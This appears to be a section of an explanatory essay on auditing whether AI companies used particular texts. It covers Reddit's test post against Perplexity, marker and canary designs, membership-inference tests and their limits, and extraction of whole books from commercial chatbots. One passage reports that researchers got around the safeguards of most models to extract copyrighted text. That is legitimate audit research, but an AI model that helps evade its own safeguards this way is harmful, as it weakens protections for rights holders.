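The discussion site Reddit licenses its posts to Google and OpenAI. *Reddit faces antitrust counterclaims over $60m Google-only crawler deal* (Rijo, 2026) reports that one of Reddit's opponents said in a court filing that since July 2024 Reddit has sent Google a robots.txt file that permits crawling and everyone else one that forbids it. In October 2025, Reddit sued Perplexity and three data-scraping companies. Its *Complaint* (2025) says that in May 2024, after Reddit demanded that Perplexity stop taking its content, Perplexity replied that it was not training AI models on Reddit posts and would respect Reddit's robots.txt.

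Reddit suspected that Perplexity was getting the posts from Google's search results, with the scraping companies' help. To check, it created a post that it says only Google's crawler could reach. Within hours, Perplexity was repeating the post's contents in its answers. Reddit concluded that Perplexity or the scraping companies must have scraped the post from Google.

If Reddit describes the test correctly, the post reached Perplexity somehow, though not necessarily through a scraped results page. Rijo reports that in July 2024 a consultant used a Google testing tool to see what Reddit was sending to Google's crawler. Probably no one did this for an unannounced post, but it shows that outsiders can get what Reddit sends to the crawler without scraping a results page. Reddit's paragraph about the test mentions only one post, and does not include the questions it asked Perplexity or a log of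 requests for the page.

The test also can't identify the supplier. Reddit itself writes that Perplexity "and/or" the other defendants scraped the post. Other evidence points to SerpApi, which listed Perplexity as a customer on its website. In principle, Google could have shown each of the three scraping companies a different invented word in the same post. The word in Perplexity's answer would have pointed to the supplier, much as unique email addresses pointed to particular Facebook apps in the CanaryTrap study. Google was able to tell the companies apart well enough to count their visits, which came to about 3.1 billion results pages with Reddit content in 13 days of July 2025.

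Perplexity replied publicly that it summarizes Reddit discussions and cites them, "just like people share links" (Search Engine Journal). It also said that it does not train foundation models (Banner Witcoff, *Reddit Sues Perplexity Alleging Illegal Scraping of Google Excerpts*, 2025). In January 2026 it told the court that a "daisy chain" of steps separated it from the alleged wrongdoing, and that merely buying scraped data did not make it liable (Bloomberg Law, *Perplexity Blasts Reddit's 'Daisy Chain' Site-Scraping Claims*).

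All of these replies could be correct even if the test worked as Reddit says. An answer engine can look up a post when someone asks a question, without training on it. If a supplier copied the post from Google, Perplexity may never have visited Reddit's site. Perplexity could then have kept its literal promise to obey Reddit's robots.txt while using the posts that Reddit wanted to protect.

On 31 July 2026, Judge Paul Engelmayer allowed most of Reddit's case against Perplexity and SerpApi to continue. The main claims concern SearchGuard, which Google uses to keep automated visitors away from its search results. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), he found it plausible that the two companies had bypassed SearchGuard, but dismissed the claims of unfair competition, unjust enrichment and selling tools for copying protected works. At this stage a judge decides only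 whether the allegations, if true, could support a claim, so the ruling does not establish that the test post proves what Reddit says it does.

SerpApi responded on 28 August with its own claims that Reddit had broken antitrust law. According to the legal blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, the judge has since also let part of the case against a second scraping company, Oxylabs, go ahead. The third company, AWMProxy, has not taken part, because Reddit has been unable to find it.

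### Controls for a marker test

An auditor should plant several markers because most may never reappear. Putting a different marker in each place can also show the route by which content was read. If the auditor puts one random word in a private document, another in the email that shares it and a third in a comment on it, the word that reappears shows which of the three was read.

For each marker, the auditor should also create a twin in the same way and keep it in the same notes, but never plant it. If a twin turns up in a chatbot's answer, the leak probably came from the auditor's own computer. The Bing test shows that this can happen, since a browser can report what its user types.

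Twins are also useful when the marker is a plausible fact that a chatbot might guess. Suppose an auditor invents ten bakeries, writes down two possible founding years for each, and tosses a coin to decide which year to put on the bakery's blocked web page. The auditor then asks the chatbot to choose between the two years for each bakery. A chatbot that had not read the pages would have a 1/2¹⁰ chance, or about 0.001, of picking all ten published years. Random canaries for detecting training rely on the same idea.

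The auditor's server should log the time and IP address of every request for a planted page. Before assigning addresses to an experiment, Kirchner and colleagues checked that nothing had already visited them, which helped rule out random scanning. Logs can also show whether a new visit preceded a chatbot's answer. An answer without a new visit would suggest that the chatbot used a stored or second-hand copy. The auditor's questions should never include the marker, because the chatbot could repeat it or search for it.

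To find out whether a company keeps the content, the auditor can delete the page and ask again a month later. If the marker still appears, a copy has survived, perhaps in a search index, a supplier's database or the model's weights. Markers are much less useful for promises about advertising, because an ad rarely repeats the words that led to it. To test those promises, the auditor would still need to compare randomly assigned accounts.

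## Can queries show that a model was trained on a particular text?

Most people who suspect a company of training on their letters or chats did not plant a marker in them beforehand. They can still check whether the model predicts the text suspiciously well. This is called membership inference, which means guessing from a model's outputs whether an item was in its training data. Items that were in the data are called members, and all others are non-members.

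Training on a text should raise the probability the model assigns to it. An auditor can measure that probability, but can only estimate what it would have been without the training.

### Scoring a text

The simplest score is the loss, the average of the negative log probabilities of the words. For a text of *T* words,

loss = −(1/*T*) × Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁ … *x*ₜ₋₁)

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to word *x*ₜ after reading the words before it. A low loss means the model predicted the text well, so the test reports a member when the loss falls below some threshold.

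A refinement called Min-K% leaves out the easy words, which any good model would predict. It averages only over *S*, the K% of words with the lowest probabilities:

Min-K% = −(1/|*S*|) × Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁ … *x*ₜ₋₁), for *t* in *S*

Suppose a private letter contains the sentence "The key is under the fern", and a company trained a model on it. The model has never encountered "The key is under the mat". These are invented probabilities for each word:

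| Word | Probability | Negative log probability |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| key | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| is | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| under | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| the | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| fern | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| mat (instead of fern) | 0.30 | 1.20 |

The fern sentence has a loss of 13.57/6, or 2.26, and the mat sentence 10.86/6, or 1.81. With K set to a third, Min-K% averages the two least likely words and gives 4.26 for the fern sentence and 3.45 for the mat sentence. Both scores make the mat sentence look more like training data, because people often leave keys under mats.

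Several other scores are meant to correct for how predictable a text is. One divides the loss by the size of the text after compression with zlib, a standard program, since predictable text compresses well. Another subtracts the average loss on slightly altered copies of the text. A third subtracts a different language model's loss on the same text, which works only if that model was not trained on the text too.

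### Comparing the model with reference models

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, took the idea of comparing models much further with their Likelihood Ratio Attack, or LiRA. The auditor trains many reference models that resemble the model under test. Each one trains on a random selection from a large pool of texts, chosen so that half of the models train on the text in question and half do not. The auditor fits a bell curve to the losses in each group and calculates

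Λ = *p*(observed loss | trained on the text) / *p*(observed loss | not trained on the text)

If Λ is well above 1, the model under test behaves more like the reference models that were trained on the text. In the example, suppose the losses in every group have a standard deviation of 0.10.

| Sentence | Observed loss | Mean loss of models trained on it | Mean loss of other models | Λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
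| Fern | 2.26 | 2.26 | 2.46 | about 7 |
| Mat | 1.81 | 1.60 | 1.80 | about 1/9 |

LiRA classifies both sentences correctly because it compares each sentence's loss with what is normal for that sentence. (Carlini and colleagues first rescale the model's confidence to fit a bell curve better, a step this example skips.) A ratio of 7 is still modest evidence. If only one in 100 such sentences were in the training data, this one would have about a 7% chance of being there.

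In a version that takes less computation, the tester trains only models that have not seen the text and measures how unusual the tested model's confidence would be among them. Even so, Carlini and colleagues used 64 reference models in their smallest experiment and 256 in most others. An outsider can't do this for ChatGPT or Gemini, because it would mean training dozens of comparable models on comparable data.

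### Why accuracy is the wrong measure

Researchers long judged membership tests by accuracy, the share of correct answers on equal numbers of members and non-members. Carlini and colleagues use two imaginary tests to explain the problem with this measure. The first gives the right answer with certainty for 0.1% of people and guesses for everybody else. The second has a 50.05% chance of being right about each person. Both have an accuracy of 50.05%, but the second could never support an accusation because it is barely better than a guess for any given person.

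The same thing happened with a real test. The simple loss test was about 60% accurate on an image classifier. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which it should have been surest were in the training data, it was right only 48% of the time. It was always right that the 1% with the highest loss were not in the training data, so it was good at ruling images out but useless for proving that the model was trained on a particular image.

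Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend fixing a low false positive rate, such as 0.1%, and reporting the power at that rate. On these images, the loss test had zero power and LiRA had 8.4%. On a small language model that had gone through its training data 20 times, LiRA's accuracy was 65.6% but its power was only 1.4%. An auditor who tested 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members of that model's training data could expect about 14 correct reports of training and one false report, and would miss the other 986 members.

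AUROC can hide the same weakness, but researchers still use it widely. In *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* (November 2026), Baidoo and Diboo were still objecting to studies that relied on accuracy and AUROC.

### How well the tests work on language models

Early results on large language models were poor even by these generous measures. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested five scores, including loss, zlib and Min-K%, on Pythia, a family of models whose training data is public. They took members from the training data and non-members from text its creators had held back. On the full mixture of texts, the AUROCs for the largest model, with 12 billion weights, ranged from 0.511 to 0.558. AUROCs exceeded 0.6 only on computer code from GitHub. The results at a false positive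 rate of 1% followed the same pattern.

One reason was that non-members shared a lot of text with members, so the model had been trained on many pieces of them too. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in the held-back Wikipedia articles also appeared in the training data, and for medical papers the figure was 41%. Duan and colleagues also found that changing a few words of a member made the tests classify it as a non-member, often with more confidence than they classified real non-members.

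None of the five scores used LiRA's large sets of reference models, so a stronger test might have done better. To find out, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025). The models had between 10 million and 1 billion weights, and each attack used 128 reference models. When the models went through their data once, as is common in large training runs, LiRA's AUROC was between 0.547 and 0.699. Using 256 reference models instead of 128 improved it by only 0.2%.

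The signal is weak because a single text has little influence on the model. These models trained on about 20 words or word pieces for every weight. A model can't store that much text word for word, so it improves mainly by learning what many texts have in common. Each text makes one of many small adjustments to the weights, and later adjustments can partly undo it. Consistent with this, Hayes and colleagues found that texts from late in training tended to be easier to detect.

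Repetition makes the signal stronger:

| Weights in the model | Training | LiRA's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 44 million | All the data, once | 0.620 |
| 44 million | Half the data, twice | 0.744 |
| 140 million | First of ten passes through the data | 0.573 |
| 140 million | Tenth of ten passes | 0.797 |

The two 44-million-weight models processed the same total amount of text, so the gain came from training on each text twice. A chat that appears only once in the training data is about the hardest case for these tests.

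Hayes and colleagues also looked at the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be in one model's training data, and 287 of them were not in it. Results for individual texts were also unstable. For many texts that were in the training data, whether LiRA detected them was close to random and could change if the researchers trained the model on the same texts in a different order. Because the strongest available test was wrong about more than a quarter of its most confident picks, an auditor can't use it to accuse a company over one letter.

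### OLMo-Detect

The models in that study were small by current standards. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, October 2026) tested larger ones, using versions of OLMo 2 with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion weights. The makers of OLMo 2 released all its training data. The benchmark contains nine kinds of text from the early, middle and final stages of training.

The researchers took unusual care to make members and non-members similar, matching them on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and quality. They rejected any non-member if 20% or more of its 13-word sequences appeared in the training data. To check the matching, they trained a simple program to tell members from non-members by their words alone, without access to OLMo. Its AUROC was 0.50 on average, no better than chance, so the two groups had no obvious difference in vocabulary.

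They then tried 15 methods that need no labeled examples, and the average AUROC was 0.58. The zlib score, one of the oldest and simplest methods, did best at 0.68. Three more methods learned from labeled members and non-members. The best of these also reached 0.68, but dropped to 0.61 on kinds of text it had not learned from. Larger models were only slightly easier to test. The average for the methods without labeled examples rose from 0.56 on the smallest model to 0.60 on the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.61 on the largest.

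The type of text mattered much more. These are averages over the more effective methods:

| Text | AUROC |
|---|---|
| GSM8K math problems, final training stage | 0.90 |
| GSM8K math problems, middle stage | 0.88 |
| Web pages | 0.62 |
| WildChat conversations with ChatGPT | 0.62 |
| Academic papers | 0.50 |
| Preference data based on WildChat | 0.50 |

GSM8K is a standard set of school math problems. Shi and colleagues checked whether such problems were easier to detect because they appeared more often in the training data. Repetition did not explain the difference, since web pages were repeated more and were harder to detect. So the high figures for math do not suggest that the tests would work on ordinary writing. Private letters and chats are probably more like the web pages and WildChat conversations than like the math problems.

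The researchers also made a shifted version of seven of the nine text types. They kept the same models and non-members but drew members at random, without matching them on date, quality or vocabulary. This choice of members significantly changed the AUROC of every unlabeled method they tried on at least three of the seven types, in one case by 0.42. The direction of the change was unpredictable. On math pages from the web, the AUROC of a loss-based test rose by 0.29, while that of the zlib test fell by 0.31. An auditor of a commercial model rarely has matched non-members, and so can't know how often a test would wrongly indicate that the model was trained on a text.

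Looking inside the model has not yet solved the problem either. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) searched the internal activity of Pythia models for signs that they had been trained on particular test questions. One result seemed significant (p = 0.0075), but the p-value rose to 0.0745 after Braun accounted for uncertainty in a correction the method relied on. The method found no such signs even in models that other researchers had deliberately trained on the questions.

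### Pooling many texts

A score that is nearly useless for one text can be informative when averaged over a thousand. Suppose a score has an AUROC of 0.55 and follows a bell curve with the same spread for members and non-members. The two averages then differ by about 0.18 standard deviations. A typical one-sided p-value for that difference would be about 0.10 with 100 texts in each group and about 0.00004 with 1,000 in each.

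*LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) describes a test based on this principle. In its example, an author who suspects that a company trained on their published books supplies passages from the books and similar passages that nobody else has seen, such as unpublished drafts. The tester divides both collections in two and calculates 52 membership scores for every passage. The tester then fits a simple statistical model to one half to find the combination of scores that best separates published passages from drafts. Finally, the tester applies that combination to the other half and checks whether it rates the published passages as significantly more likely to be training data than the drafts. AdFisher also used separate data for fitting and testing in its study of Google's ads.

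On the largest Pythia model, this method detected training on all 20 types of text that Maini and colleagues tried, with p-values below 0.1 and often below 10⁻³⁰. More than half of the text types needed only about 100 passages. When they compared two sets of unseen passages, they got no false positives in 20 tests. That is encouraging, but it is still consistent with a false positive rate of up to 14%, and a p-value threshold of 0.1 is lenient for an accusation.

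The method also works only if the unseen passages are the same kind of text as the suspect ones. Drafts may not qualify if an editor has polished the published text. The unseen passages must have stayed private. The tester also needs the model's loss, and Maini and colleagues imagine a court or other trusted party obtaining that access.

*Scaling Up Membership Inference* (2024) extends the approach to a single long document by treating its paragraphs as the collection. But its method uses 1,000 known members and 1,000 known non-members to learn how to combine the scores, and an outsider rarely has a list of texts that a commercial model definitely trained on.

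### Services that return only text

All the scores described so far require log probabilities, which many commercial services do not report. In November 2026, Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues published a method in *Uncovering the Tells* that needs only the words a model produces. The auditor gives the model the beginning of a text and records the next word it writes, then repeats this with three excerpts from similar texts placed before the beginning.

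The excerpts often help the model predict the right word in a text it has never encountered, but they are more likely to cause errors if it has memorized the text. Each position in the text scores +1 if the excerpts turn a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if they do the reverse, and 0 if they make no difference. A collection with many negative scores is more likely to have been in the training data.

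Only about 10% of positions change, so testing every word would waste most of the queries. Lau and colleagues instead test 16 positions per text, chosen from words that also appear in the excerpts. With 100 texts and two queries per position, an audit takes at most 3,200 queries.

Lau and colleagues tried this on 11 open models with known training data. Their score distinguished whole collections in the training data from whole collections outside it with an AUROC of 0.952, compared with 0.732 for a test of whether models could continue the texts word for word. At a false positive rate of 5%, it detected 89% of the collections in the training data. But the unseen collections were all newer than the models' training data and often differed in subject, and the OLMo-Detect results show how much such differences can distort a test. Lau and colleagues describe their score as a measure of how closely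 a collection resembles the training data. That is useful for checking whether a model was trained on a public exam, but less useful for showing that a company used one person's emails rather than millions of similar ones.

The results on commercial models were disappointing. For Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models, texts that the researchers expected to be in the training data scored about the same as texts from 2026. The test didn't work properly on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, because 93% of the replies without excerpts read like a chatbot's answers instead of continuing the text. The method also needs prefill, a feature that lets a customer write the start of the model's reply, and some companies have withdrawn it from newer models. Better models may also be harder to test this way, because a model that already predicts nearly every word correctly makes few errors that the excerpts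 could fix.

### Recovering long passages

The most convincing evidence that a model was trained on a text is a long passage of that text in the model's output. Suppose a model that had never seen a novel could still guess each next word correctly 80% of the time, which is far better than it could really do. Its chance of producing 100 correct words in a row would be 0.8¹⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. As with a planted random word, coincidence is not a serious explanation, and the auditor doesn't need log probabilities or matched non-members.

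In 2025, A. Feder Cooper and colleagues recovered whole books almost word for word from Llama 3.1 70B, a model whose weights Meta had released. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, then tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They supplied a short piece from the start of each book, usually a sentence or two, and repeatedly asked for more. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly and appeared in the right order. These are the results for the first Harry Potter book:

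| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table does not rank the models by how much they memorized. They also had to get around safeguards in every model except Grok. Claude produced nearly all of three more books, *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. Once a model had started to continue the Harry Potter book, recovering text from it cost from $1.37 for GPT-4.1 to about $120 for Claude.

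As a control, Ahmed and colleagues tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after the training data cutoffs of all four models. None of the models got past the opening. When tested on *A Game of Thrones*, GPT-4.1 wrote a scene with the right characters and events, but no passage long and exact enough to count. A model could learn the plot from reviews or fan sites, so an accurate plot is much weaker evidence of training on the book than reproduced sentences are.

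Even when a model reproduces a passage exactly, the output does not show which copy the model trained on. Pirated copies of these books circulate widely online, and people quote the books on many websites. If a model reproduced a private email, an auditor would have to establish that the recipient had not posted it somewhere and that the chatbot had not found it with a search tool.

Failure to recover a text is weak evidence that the model didn't train on it. Ahmed and colleagues recovered 10% or less of most of the books they tested, though they had mainly chosen books that Llama was already known to have memorized. GPT-4.1 refused to continue past the end of the first Harry Potter chapter, so it may have memorized more than it reproduced.

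Texts that appear only once are harder still. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be training data and checked whether they could extract the ones that were in the training data. Even for the easiest one, an auditor would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of getting the model to produce the next 50 words or word pieces.

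## Why can a membership test accuse a model that never saw the text?

A text can get a suspicious membership score without having been in the training data. It may be easy to predict, or it may resemble thousands of texts that were in the data. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that nobody outside the company can rule out such explanations for a commercial model, and that better scores will not change this. Their argument has three premises:

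1. To prove that a company trained on a text, the accuser must show that the test rarely reports training when there was none.
2. This false positive rate concerns models trained without the text. It is the share of such models that the test would flag.
3. Nobody outside the company can produce such models.

If all three are true, an outsider can't put a limit on the false positive rate, so no membership score can serve as proof.

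### Do the premises hold?

Some uses of a membership test don't require a known false positive rate. Zhang and colleagues accept that researchers can use these tests to compare privacy defenses, or to choose which of a model's outputs to check by hand. But even a civil court, which usually asks only which account is more probable, needs some idea of how often models that never saw the text would get the same score. Without it, the court can't tell how much the score should raise suspicion, if at all.

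An extreme example from the paper helps explain why the false positive rate concerns models rather than texts. Suppose a company leaves a letter out of its training data. Because training involves chance, half of the models it might have produced have a loss of 0 on the letter, and the other half have a loss of 1. All of them have a loss of 1 on every other text outside the training data. An auditor who reports that a model was trained on the letter whenever its loss is below 0.5 would wrongly accuse half of the possible models. But the auditor has only one model, so they check the test on other texts that the company did not train on. The test flags none of them, and the auditor concludes that the false positive rate is zero.

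Write *T*(*f*, *x*) for the loss of model *f* on text *x*, and *c* for the threshold. The auditor needs

Pr[*T*(*f*, *x*) < *c*], across the models *f* that the company might have trained without *x*

but has measured

Pr[*T*(*f*, *x′*) < *c*], across other unseen texts *x′*, for a single model *f*

Picking a text at random from *N* equally suitable ones avoids this problem, provided the choice affects nothing else in the training data. If the company does not train on the chosen text, that text has at most a *k*/*N* chance of ranking among the *k* best-scoring of the *N*, whatever model the company produces. Canaries planted in advance rely on this. But nobody picked most letters and books at random, so auditors have tried to assemble comparable texts afterwards.

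The third premise rests on cost and secrecy. Hayes and colleagues could train small models with and without a given text, but outsiders lack the data and the money to do the same for ChatGPT. OpenAI could do it at great expense, but if it were willing to open its training data, an auditor could search the data for the text instead. The argument therefore seems right about ordinary texts and commercial models, unless there is a good enough substitute for training models with and without the text.

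### Later texts and blind classifiers

The most common substitute is to measure the false positive rate on texts from after the model's training cutoff, the date when the company says its training data ends. These texts usually can't be in the data, but they also differ systematically from older ones in subject and style, which researchers call a distribution shift.

Suppose a model with a 2023 cutoff predicts a newspaper's 2021 articles much better than its 2025 articles. Even if the company removed all of the newspaper's articles before training, the model would still have learned about the people and events of 2021 from other outlets, which would make the older articles easier to predict. Testing more articles would make the p-value smaller without making the accusation any more accurate.

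Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, measured how much these differences alone can achieve. They took eight collections that researchers had used to evaluate membership tests, and separated the members from the non-members with simple programs that never queried a model. These blind classifiers beat the best published result on all eight. Six of them are listed here:

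| Collection | Measure | Best published test | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia pages (WikiMIA) | Power at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Project Gutenberg books | Power at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| Scientific papers, all earlier months against one later month | Power at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| Image captions (LAION-MI) | Power at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 8.9% |
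| Scientific papers, one month against the next | Power at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Book excerpts (BookMIA) | AUROC | 0.88 | 0.91 |

The WikiMIA members come from before 2017 and the non-members from after the start of 2023. A program that only looked for dates in the text found 52.3% of the members at a 5% false positive rate, which beat the best published test. Another program that looked at which words each text contained found 94.7%.

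The Gutenberg collection shows how hard it is to remove such differences. Its makers chose only books first published between 1850 and 1910, so members and non-members came from the same period. But Project Gutenberg had added the members before February 2019 and the non-members afterwards, and in between it had changed details of each file's header, such as whether links ended in ".htm" or ".html". Even when Das and colleagues used only the text of the books, their classifier identified 16.6% of the members at a 1% false positive rate.

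A test could therefore do well on these collections without detecting any traces of training. The published tests may still detect such traces, but these results can't show that they do. OLMo-Detect avoided much of the problem by carefully matching its members and non-members, but it was built with access to the model's full training data.

Some researchers have tried to shrink the shift by comparing texts from just before the cutoff with texts from just after it. This mostly worked for papers from February and March 2023, where the blind classifier found only 2.7% of the members at a 1% false positive rate. But the March papers were still about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4", which OpenAI released that month, or a term from the template of a conference whose deadline was that month.

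The fairer comparison left the membership tests with very low power, and the best one found only 2.5% of the February papers. Zhang and colleagues point out that the company may have collected some sources long before the official cutoff, in which case none of the February papers would be in the data even if thousands of older ones were. Recent texts have also had less time to spread across the web, and models memorize repeated texts more easily. Even a sound result for February would not show whether the company had trained on a book from 2015.

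### Unpublished drafts

The dataset inference test of Maini and colleagues avoids the problem of dates by using unpublished drafts as non-members. But editing alone can make the published version easier to predict, even for a model that never saw it.

Zhang and colleagues consider a second problem more serious, because it would remain even if the author had chosen the published version at random. Suppose J. K. Rowling had drawn her hero's name from a list on which "Leo Osborne" was as likely as "Harry Potter". Even if a company removed every excerpt of the books from its training data, its model would still assign a higher probability to the published text than to a version about Leo Osborne, because the web is full of reviews, news and fan sites about Harry Potter. A fair comparison would require replacing Harry with Leo throughout the web and in everything the books have influenced, then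 training the model again. Most texts in copyright disputes have this problem, though a diary that nobody else has read does not.

A test can wrongly report training even when the suspect and unseen texts are split at random. Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, shuffled 1,400 posts by a single blogger and trained an existing model further on 450 of them. They then applied the dataset inference test to two groups of posts left out of training, treating one as the suspect texts and the other as the unseen ones. The test wrongly reported training every time, with a p-value of 0.002 when it used five excerpts from each post and below 0.001 when it used ten or more.

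According to the researchers, each post has its own topic and vocabulary, so the two groups differ slightly, and using more excerpts from each post widens the gap. As with ads from the same browser, an auditor who divides posts at random can avoid this problem by reducing each post to one number before testing. That would not help with drafts, because authors do not choose at random which ones to publish.

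### Near-duplicates

A test may also flag a text the model never saw because the model was trained on something similar. Rezaei and Liu (2022) studied this with image classifiers in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*. They took images that membership tests had identified as training data and found or created similar ones that were not in the data. The false positive rate on these similar images was up to several thousand times higher than on the dataset as a whole.

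Rezaei and Liu imagine a trial in which an auditor presents a list of images and a test with a very low false positive rate. The accused company then produces new images that closely resemble those on the list, and the test flags them too. They compare this to studies of how well examiners match bullets to guns. When the right gun was always among the options, the false positive rate was 0.02%, but in a study without that guarantee it was 1.5%. Rezaei and Liu suggest that membership tests may be better at showing that a model was trained on some photo of a person than that it was trained on a particular one. That could be enough to test a promise never to train on a user's photos, if the company had no other source of photos of that person.

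Language models may behave differently. Duan and colleagues found that changing a few words of a training text made tests classify it as a non-member, the opposite of what happened with the images. But a language model can also reproduce a text that was not in its training data if the data contained near-duplicates of it.

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, demonstrated this by retraining models of up to 2.8 billion weights without the texts in question. They first collected passages of 50 words or word pieces that a model could complete exactly when given the first half. The model with 1.6 billion weights completed 151,598 of them. They then deleted every exact copy of these passages from the training data and trained a new model, which could still complete about 40% of them.

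The researchers looked up some of the surviving passages and found near-duplicates of each one in the training data. When they also deleted any text that shared five consecutive word pieces with one of the passages, the new model completed only about 1%, and more of these were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment with a version of OLMo 2 and found that software licenses and other standard wording were especially common among the passages its model could complete.

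In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues took recent texts of about 1,000 characters, including part of a news article. They created as many as 2,000 damaged copies of each text, for example by replacing half of the word pieces with random ones, and trained existing models further on these copies. Even a model with half a billion weights learned to complete one of the original texts exactly, although no copy shared a long run of word pieces with that text. A company could therefore search its data for an article, find no match, and still have a model that reproduces it. The company would still have used the article in the sense defined earlier, because a different article would have produced different copies and so a different model.

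Long reproduced passages are still good evidence despite these results. Liu and colleagues found no case in which a model creatively produced a passage without either a similar text or a recognizable pattern to follow. If a chatbot repeats several pages of a private letter without looking it up, its maker almost certainly trained it on some version of the letter, though perhaps only on a reply that quoted it.

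### GPT-4o and the O'Reilly books

In *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) used a membership test to investigate a suspicion that OpenAI had trained on books from the technical publisher O'Reilly Media without a license. The publisher makes parts of each book free and puts the rest behind a paywall. Tim O'Reilly, one of the researchers, is the publisher's chief executive, and the O'Reilly Foundation provided part of the funding.

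The researchers used a method called DE-COP, which gives the model a multiple-choice quiz. One option is a real passage of about 120 words, and the other three are paraphrases, here written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers tested each passage with the options in all 24 possible orders and measured how often the model picked the original. Guessing would give 25%, but GPT-4o picked the original 78% of the time even for books published after its October 2023 cutoff, because it can often tell human writing from a paraphrase. The researchers therefore compared average scores for books from before and after each model's cutoff.

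These are the results for the paywalled text:

| Model | AUROC | 95% confidence interval | Permutation test p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.82 | 0.60–0.96 | 0.014 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.56 | 0.28–0.83 | 0.36 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.54 | 0.28–0.77 | 0.38 |

For GPT-4o, the test compared 19 older books with only five newer ones. An AUROC of 0.82 means that the older book had the higher score in about 78 of the 95 possible pairs. A Bonferroni correction for testing three models raises the p-value to about 0.04. Chance is therefore a fairly unlikely explanation, but a distribution shift is still possible because nobody assigned publication dates to the books at random.

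The quiz reduces the problem of dates because each passage appears alongside paraphrases that mention the same people and products. But GPT-4o may have learned more about older technical subjects, which would make it better at spotting paraphrases about them. Rosenblat and colleagues point out that GPT-4o Mini has the same cutoff and showed almost no difference between older and newer books. This is weak reassurance, because a smaller model may be worse both at memorizing books and at exploiting a difference in dates.

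In a better check, they pretended that the cutoff fell on other dates. If writing or subjects had changed gradually, false cutoffs should also have separated the books. With individual passages from all parts of the books, the real cutoff gave an AUROC of 0.635, with a confidence interval of 0.504 to 0.750. Earlier false cutoffs gave only 0.53 to 0.58. Some later ones gave more than the real cutoff, which led them to discover that the publisher had released draft chapters of two of the five "unseen" books before October 2023. If OpenAI trained on those drafts, the study underestimates the difference. The early releases also leave only three books that GPT-4o could not have seen as drafts.

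GPT-4o's AUROC was 0.82 for paywalled text and 0.64 for free text, but the free text consists largely of chapter openings. Paywalled text no longer had the higher AUROC when the last free passage in each chapter was compared with the first paywalled one. The free passages scored 0.80 and the paywalled passages 0.74, a difference that was not significant.

There is still moderate evidence that GPT-4o was trained on text from some of the older books. The result held up when the researchers used paraphrases from two other models and when they left out any single book. The result does not identify which books OpenAI used or show that the company got past the paywall. All the books were in LibGen, a pirate library, and excerpts could have come from other websites or from users' questions. Rosenblat and colleagues call the finding preliminary. Zhang and colleagues say an accusation requires knowing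 how often models trained without the books would get such a result, and that rate is not known here.

### Attempts to repair the comparison

If no suitable unseen texts exist, an auditor could try to generate them. Zhao and colleagues train a language model on part of the suspect collection, then give it the beginnings of other passages from the collection and have it write new endings. The real endings are the suspect texts, and the generated ones serve as non-members. Because generated text differs from human text, they train two classifiers to tell the endings apart, one using only the text and the other also using membership scores from the model under test. If the scores improve the classification significantly, they conclude that the model was trained on the suspect texts.

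The method gave the right answer for the blog posts and for all 16 kinds of text the researchers tried on a Pythia model, whether or not the texts were in the training data. But four of the 16 p-values for texts outside the data were between 0.06 and 0.09, close to the threshold of 0.05, and 16 tests without a false alarm are consistent with a false positive rate of up to 17%. The method also assumes that the text-only classifier finds every difference between real and generated endings that could affect the membership scores. A small classifier may miss some, since the model under test may be far better at telling human writing from imitations, as GPT-4o was in the O'Reilly quiz. Nor does the method remove the effects of publication, since other websites may quote the real endings but not the generated ones.

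Another approach limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of accusations that are wrong. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2025) compare each suspect item with a calibration set of known non-members in *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control*. Suppose an auditor has 999 calibration texts, and four of them look at least as much like training data as a suspect letter does. The letter's p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.005. If 20 of 100 suspect letters have p-values of 0.005 or less, the method multiplies 0.005 by 100/20 to get 0.025. This is below a limit of 5%, so the auditor could report all 20 letters.

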